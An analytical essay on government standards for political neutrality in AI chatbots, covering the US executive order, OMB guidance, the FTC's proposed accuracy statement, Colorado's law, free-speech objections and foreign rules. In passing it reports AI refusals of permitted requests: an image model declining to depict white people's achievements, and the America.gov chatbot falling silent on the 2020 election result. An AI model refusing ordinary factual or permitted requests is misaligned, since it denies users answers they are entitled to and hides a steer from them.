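The hardest thing to agree on is how to judge an answer when a user asks for only one side. Anthropic would accept a one-sided essay if the model writes an equally good one for the other side, while the same essay would count as "only pro" under the Swedish categories. The simplest solution is to report separate scores for open questions and for requests to argue a case, without ever combining them. Graders should not know which model they are judging, and a panel from both parties should check a sample of any AI grader's decisions.

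If testers published every question in advance, developers could train their models on the list. The testers could instead publish the rules and some examples, then draw new questions by the same rules for each round and release them afterwards.

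## Whether a government can set or supply a neutral standard

If testers cannot agree on a definition of bias, a government could choose one for them. The United States has done this for language models that federal agencies buy, and it has proposed something similar for chatbots sold to the public. China and the European Union have their own rules.

### The case for an official standard

A government that buys a chatbot to answer questions about taxes or veterans' benefits may, like any customer, specify what it wants. Citizens will also ask the chatbot about disputed subjects, so someone in the agency has to decide how it should respond. Since taxpayers of every party pay for the answers, it is reasonable to ask that the answers be honest and favour no party.

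Governments also police what companies claim about their products. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the law on deceptive practices applies to AI products. The FTC has already pursued companies such as DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies for misrepresenting what their AI could do. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically balanced while training it to favour one party, a case against it would go only a little further than these. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that as people get more of their information through AI systems, the integrity of those systems becomes a consumer protection issue.

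The other main argument for official standards is accountability. Most people keep the default settings of a few popular products, so a handful of companies already set a standard for millions of users. Voters can remove a president or a legislature but not a company's chief executive. This is an advantage of official standards, provided that voters can find out what the officials did. Accountability doesn't help much when two elected bodies want opposite things, as happened with Colorado.

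### What federal agencies may buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires any language model that agencies buy to be developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

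The second principle mainly requires neutrality of aim, because it includes the word "intentionally". A slant that a model picks up from web text by accident would not violate it. A developer can also keep a deliberate slant by disclosing it, for example by publishing the system prompt. In this respect the order is closer than its title suggests to the view that disclosure should replace neutrality.

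The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor has to supply four things: a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

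- the system prompt, and what the safety filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with the rules of another government

The last item covers European law, and presumably Colorado's as well, since it refers to any government other than the federal one.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Under the memorandum, they should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor would then pay for removing the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

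The rules do not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. They also exempt AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork, and models that agencies get under a free open-source licence. So a company can do business with the government without using a neutral model for everything.

OMB sets no passing score. It suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is similar to Anthropic's method, but vendors choose their own tests and report the results. An agency that received only OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT would have little idea that a result like the Washington Post's was possible. The flexibility is deliberate, since Trump told OMB to "avoid over-prescription". It spares companies from having to pass a badly designed test, but it also leaves them without a score to cite if an official dislikes a model's answer.

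### Naming particular ideas as bias

In the order, Trump names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma", and his definition of it combines different things. Part of it, such as the distortion of facts about race or sex, concerns accuracy and equal treatment. One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is a failure of neutrality of procedure whatever one thinks of DEI.

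Another part of the definition covers the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Some of these concepts are at least partly claims about the world. Psychologists disagree, for instance, about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behavior. A truthful answer would describe the evidence and the disagreement, as the first principle requires. But the order doesn't explain when describing a concept becomes incorporating it, so a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject or dismiss it.

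The order names no right-wing ideas. Its defenders can reply that DEI is only an example, that the principle forbids partisan judgements of every kind, and that Trump was responding to mistakes companies had made. OMB's version of the second principle improves on the order's by leaving out the words "such as DEI", which makes its wording even-handed. However, the memorandum implements the order and does not replace it, and a vendor that wants to keep its contracts knows which mistakes the president cares about most.

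The effects may also reach people who never use a government chatbot. Companies often sell agencies the same underlying model they sell to everyone else, so a change made in training for one customer can affect all of them. A vendor can limit this by giving the government's version its own system prompt, which the memorandum allows.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply to companies that sell AI, whoever their customers are. Trump asked for it in another executive order, 14365, in December 2025. Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the FTC missed its March deadline and that some observers thought it had quietly dropped the idea. The FTC published the proposal on 1 July.

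The statement would be guidance about how the Commission intends to use an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the Commission's earlier AI initiatives were mostly about false claims of what a product could do. This one is about how a company designs the product. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

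1. Companies market AI as a tool for solving problems. In doing so they promise, "explicitly and implicitly", the best output that the technology allows.
2. People believe the promise. The Commission cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
3. Users can therefore reasonably expect a system to put accuracy first unless the company tells them otherwise.
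4. A company that deliberately steers the system towards some other aim, without telling them, is likely to be deceiving them.

The fourth step depends on the distinction between error and steering. As the discussion of the accuracy view explained, ordinary hallucinations count as errors and are permitted. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the Commission's examples of steering, including building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

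This line is hard to draw because the Commission accepts that every AI system balances accuracy against other aims, such as clarity and brevity. A company therefore breaks the law only if it pursues an aim that users would not expect, and the Commission does not say how to identify one. The line will also move as the technology improves. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with about 20 colleagues from other states, warns that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations. Suppose a developer could halve the number of invented quotations by adding a check that delays each answer by two seconds, but decides not to. The remaining errors would come partly from a decision to put speed before accuracy, and it is hard to say whether users would expect that.

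A company can avoid the charge of deception by making clear to users that its model prioritises "objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough if the company's advertising still gives the impression that users will get the most accurate answer possible. The law firm adds that nobody knows whether it would be enough to say that a system's outputs are designed to comply with the law.

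The Commission approved the proposal for publication by two votes to none, and the comment period ended on 31 July 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Democrats had won the Senate in November's elections and were projected to win the House. Rijo expects this to prevent Congress from overriding state AI laws for at least two years, and to let Democrats use subpoenas and confirmation votes to influence federal agencies. The Commission could still adopt the statement without Congress.

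### One adjustment under two laws

The Commission's main example of a law that pushes companies into deception is Colorado's AI law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes its two versions. The original, from 2024, required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and to assess the risks in advance. After industry criticism, a delayed start date and a federal lawsuit, Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

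The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated decisions in seven areas, including jobs, housing and healthcare. It drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and instead applies the state's existing discrimination law to the tools that make these decisions. Companies have to tell people before using such a tool. Anyone who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The FTC thinks this version "poses many of the same concerns", because developers who fear liability may still alter what their systems produce.

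An invented hiring tool shows what the two governments disagree about. An employer wants applicants who will stay for at least a year, and the tool predicts which ones will. It marks people down for gaps in their employment history, and more women than men have such gaps because they took time off to care for children. The developer removes this factor. Out of 500 men and 500 women, the tool now recommends:

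| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 200 (40%) | 176 (35.2%) |
| Women recommended | 120 (24%) | 144 (28.8%) |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 60% | 82% |
| Recommended applicants who would stay a year | 256 of 320 | 252 of 320 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign of discrimination. By that measure, the developer has removed a bias, in the sense of unfair treatment of a group. (Whether the original tool was illegal would depend partly on whether the employer had a good enough reason for using the factor.) By the FTC's standard, the developer has added a bias. The employer asked for people who would stay, but the tool now serves a second aim and makes four fewer good recommendations as a result. If the developer didn't mention this, it may have deceived the employer.

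If the gaps had not predicted who would stay, and had mattered only because managers once disliked them, removing the factor might instead have raised the last figure from 256 to 260, and the two standards would not have conflicted. A group of attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts and Colorado, maintains that correcting for bias does not make a model less accurate. They cite a genetic test that works less well for patients who aren't white because its data came mostly from white people. The FTC assumes that such corrections do reduce accuracy. Each side is right about some tools, and only measuring a particular tool can show whether correcting it reduces accuracy.

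The FTC's case is weak even for the tool in the table. The employer is bound by discrimination law too, and would probably be alarmed to learn that the tool did not comply with it. The attorneys general argue that most customers expect a product to comply with the law. The developer could also tell the employer about the change, which Steptoe identifies as a way to satisfy both governments.

This matters for the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. The FTC Act does not expressly override state laws, as the Commission concedes. Courts can still set a state law aside if companies cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's aims. If a company can obey both laws by being open about its design, the Commission would probably have to rely on the argument about obstruction. Courts will decide the question, and the Commission cannot settle it with a policy statement.

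The argument from accountability is also limited here, because there are elected officials on both sides of the dispute. The attorneys general describe anti-discrimination laws as value judgements that legislatures make "through the democratic process". That is true of Colorado's law, but Trump also holds office because voters elected him.

### Objections from civil-rights groups

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, objects that the Commission has the problem backwards. It lists studies of discrimination by AI systems used in lending, hiring and healthcare, and notes that the Commission cites no case in which an attempt to comply with a civil-rights law deceived a customer.

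This is a fair criticism of the Commission's priorities, but it does not defeat the legal theory. The FTC has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them. It need not prove that anybody was actually deceived, as Free Press (2026), a media campaign group, acknowledges in its comment.

The Lawyers' Committee also disputes that the public trusts AI, citing surveys in which people say they do not. The surveys and the Commission's 90% figure may both be right, because people often use information without checking it even when they doubt the source.

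A stronger objection is that the proposal could lead companies to do less to prevent discrimination, even if the Commission never brought a case. If a tool for landlords approves white applicants and rejects black applicants with similar records, the Lawyers' Committee argues, repairing it could count as deception under the Commission's theory. The Commission might reply that this tool was inaccurate to begin with. But it has not explained how to tell a permitted repair from forbidden steering, so a cautious company might not risk a repair.

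### The First Amendment objection

Free-speech groups mostly object to the proposal's effect on chatbots' answers. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The legal version of this argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case.

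The case was about laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large social media companies could moderate posts. The states said the companies were suppressing conservative opinions. Texas's law included a neutrality rule that prohibited companies from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Court's majority reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges the posts in a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. The government may not override those decisions to make public debate more balanced, even if the debate is lopsided.

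The ACLU (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union, applies this reasoning to AI. When OpenAI publishes rules telling ChatGPT to avoid gore or to rely on trustworthy sources, it is making the kind of editorial choice that the Court protected. Penalising a developer for "undisclosed ideological objectives" would then be an attempt to correct the balance of opinion, which the Court ruled out. (xAI used a similar argument about editorial judgement against Colorado, so the principle would protect Grok's prompts as much as Claude's.)

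The ACLU separates speech from conduct. A chatbot's essay on immigration is speech, but a tool that rejects job applicants is making a decision, and the state may forbid discriminatory decisions whether a person or a program makes them. The ACLU can therefore oppose the FTC's proposal while defending laws like Colorado's. The distinction is sensible and fits most cases, but it is harder to apply when a manager asks an ordinary chatbot which of two candidates sounds better, because the answer is text that may determine who gets the job.

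*Moody* also settles less than the ACLU implies. The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional, and sent both cases back so that lower courts could examine everything the laws covered. It left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. That question applies even more to a chatbot's answer than to a feed, because nobody at the company wrote or chose the answer. But the company does set the rules behind the answer, so the argument that it is expressing itself is stronger for a system prompt than for a slant that came from the training text by accident.

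The Commission has not answered these objections in a final statement. Arnold & Porter expects it to say that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works well when a company has made a specific promise, such as advertising that its chatbot scored 95% on a named test of even-handedness. If the real score was 70%, the Commission can prove the claim false without taking a political position. But the argument works badly when the company has promised only to be "helpful", because the Commission would have to decide what an undistorted answer about the minimum wage looks like before it could show that the chatbot's answer was distorted.

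Requiring disclosure instead of neutrality doesn't fully avoid the problem. The ACLU cites a 2024 federal appeals court ruling against California's attempt to make social media companies report how they moderate subjects like hate speech. The court regarded this as forcing the companies to express opinions on contested political questions. A law requiring every chatbot to carry a label such as "leans left" could fail for the same reason. Labels are legally safer if they are voluntary or if a buyer asks for them.

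### The free-market objection

Free-market analysts accept more of the Commission's premises. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that state AI laws are a growing burden, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related proposals nationwide, most of them in the states. A company can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. The institute wants Congress to address this with a national law.

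But it opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech-policing" by the FTC. Unlike the civil-rights groups, it would be glad to see many state rules go, but it objects that the FTC would replace several regulators' opinions about good answers with its own. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue also that terms like "accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output" are too vague to follow, especially since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

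Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food aimed at children, and that Congress responded by reducing its powers. The comparison is a warning that an agency that stretches its authority may lose some of it, but it isn't evidence that the agency would use that authority unfairly. As evidence of unfairness, critics can point to a press release (FTC, 2026) in which the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says that the final policy will advance "President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. A regulator that describes its work this way will struggle to persuade Democrats that it judges ideology neutrally.

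### China and the European Union

China's government doesn't claim to be neutral between political views. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine state power or national unity. The same rules require companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and religion, and to make answers more accurate. A Chinese developer can therefore work on fairness and accuracy in most subjects and still have to slant its model's answers about the Communist Party.

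The technical standard that accompanied these rules in 2024 was precise. A developer should have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. It should refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. Criteria like these remove vagueness and limit needless refusals, but they don't make the list of forbidden questions fair.

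The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses unfair treatment of people. Its stated purpose is to promote trustworthy AI "in accordance with Union values", which include democracy and fundamental rights (European Union, 2024). Developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, must check their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose, which is the principle behind the example of the self-driving car from Pittsburgh. In some cases, the Act allows developers to process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find and correct a bias.

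These duties require developers to look for bias but don't specify how much is acceptable. Companies need technical standards to know what to do, but these have been slow to arrive. The European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of such standards and other help.

The rules discussed here apply to different things and define the fault differently:

| Rules | What they apply to | What counts as a fault |
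|---|---|---|
| US order on federal purchases | Language models that agencies buy | Untruthful answers, or deliberate partisan judgements that users cannot see |
| FTC proposal | AI systems that companies market | Undisclosed steering away from what users ask for or expect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Automated decisions in seven areas | Illegal discrimination, or failing to give notice and review |
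| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI offered to the public | Content against core socialist values, among other things |
| EU rules on data | High-risk systems | Uncorrected biases that threaten safety, rights or equal treatment |

A hiring tool could satisfy the European and Colorado rules and still draw objections from the FTC. A chatbot that met China's rules on political content would probably fail the American order, unless its developer disclosed the slant. Each of these governments can call its standard reasonable, but a company that sells the same model everywhere can't treat any of these standards as the neutral one.

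### The fairness doctrine

The United States has tried to require political balance before. From 1949 to 1987, under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. A station's coverage had to be fair as a whole, but it did not have to balance every programme.

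The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, partly because frequencies were limited and the government had to decide who could use them. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that imposed a similar duty on newspapers, despite the argument that a few owners controlled most of the press. Chatbots are more like newspapers in this respect, because few companies can afford to train a leading model but nobody needs a scarce government licence to offer one. A fairness doctrine for chatbots would therefore probably fail in court.

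Its history also suggests how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose a station could earn $500 from a programme about a disputed dam, but there was a one in four chance that opponents would win free airtime worth $3,000. The expected cost would be

0.25 × $3,000 = $750

so the station would do better to broadcast music. The FCC eventually concluded that the doctrine was discouraging the coverage it was meant to encourage. Talk radio, much of it conservative, grew quickly after 1987. The end of the doctrine was probably one reason, though music was also moving to FM at the time, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast. For a chatbot, the equivalent of playing music is refusing to discuss politics.

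Politicians also used the doctrine against their opponents. In the 1960s Democrats organised complaints against right-wing radio stations, and a Kennedy administration official later admitted that the aim was to harass the stations until they found their broadcasts too expensive to continue. The rule formally applied equally to both sides, but enforcement depended on who complained, and a well-organised party could file more complaints.

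### The America.gov chatbot

A government can also supply answers itself. In September 2026 the chatbot on America.gov, a federal website, contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election, which he lost and still says he won. It later stopped answering questions on the subject.

Only those two facts and their order are known. The timing makes a deliberate change likely, but it doesn't show who made the change or why. It is plausible that an official saw the first answers and had them stopped to protect the president. But the company that supplied the model might have acted without being asked, or someone might have added a filter for all questions about elections, as many chatbots have had.

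Some of this would be easy to check. If the chatbot still answered questions about who won in 2016 and 2024, a general filter on elections would be an unlikely explanation. Publishing the system prompts from before and after the change, with dates and the names of the people who approved them, would answer most of the remaining questions.

The silence is a problem whatever caused it. Who won the 2020 election is a question of fact, and the first principle of Trump's own order is that models should answer such questions truthfully. Refusing to answer also isn't neutral, because a truthful answer would correct only one side. The FTC regulates companies, not the government, but its examples of steering include avoiding sensitive topics without telling users. A company whose model refused without explanation, as America.gov may have done, could therefore face FTC scrutiny.

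The case shows why a government's accountability to voters is less reassuring when the facts embarrass it. Voters can punish officials for hiding something only if they notice. The case does not show that every official chatbot will serve the president, because the first answers suggest that nobody had trained the model to agree with him, or that any attempt had failed.

### Whether outside control would answer the objections

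Independent testing would help most with federal purchases. At present the vendor chooses the test, runs it and reports the result. An agency could pay an outside laboratory to give every model the same paired requests, without telling the graders which model wrote each answer. This would make it harder for vendors to select flattering results and for officials to penalize a model over one unwelcome answer. Someone would still have to tell the laboratory what to measure. An even-handedness test and a count of one-sided answers could rank the same models in opposite orders, as the tests of ChatGPT showed.

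The FTC could address the complaint about vagueness by publishing its criteria. It could state which aims it considers unexpected and give examples of repairs to a hiring tool that it would allow. Companies would then have less reason to stop working against discrimination. But China's refusal quotas show that criteria can be public, exact and partisan. Publication lets people see a slant in the rules, but whether they can change it depends on the rest of the political system.

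Cross-party control most directly addresses the fear that one party will define neutrality for the other. The FTC was designed to have such control, and no more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. But this rule doesn't guarantee the minority party a seat. Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and there was no Democrat to vote on the proposal in July 2026.

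A stricter rule would require both parties to agree before a standard took effect. The Federal Election Commission works roughly this way. It has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks. Deadlock may be acceptable in a regulator of speech, because a standard that either party can block is unlikely to treat only one side's ideas as dogma. This arrangement would still leave out people who support neither party, and the two parties could agree on something false or self-serving, such as a rule that chatbots should avoid discussing corruption in Congress.

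None of these safeguards removes the First Amendment objection to policing what chatbots tell the public. If the government may not correct the balance of private speech, it may not do so through an independent laboratory or a bipartisan committee either. The safeguards are more useful when the government buys a chatbot or speaks through one, because someone in government has to set a standard anyway. An agency could publish its tests and results, have members of both parties approve the questions, and keep a public record of every change to its chatbot's instructions. Private developers could adopt the same test if they found it fair, but would not have to.
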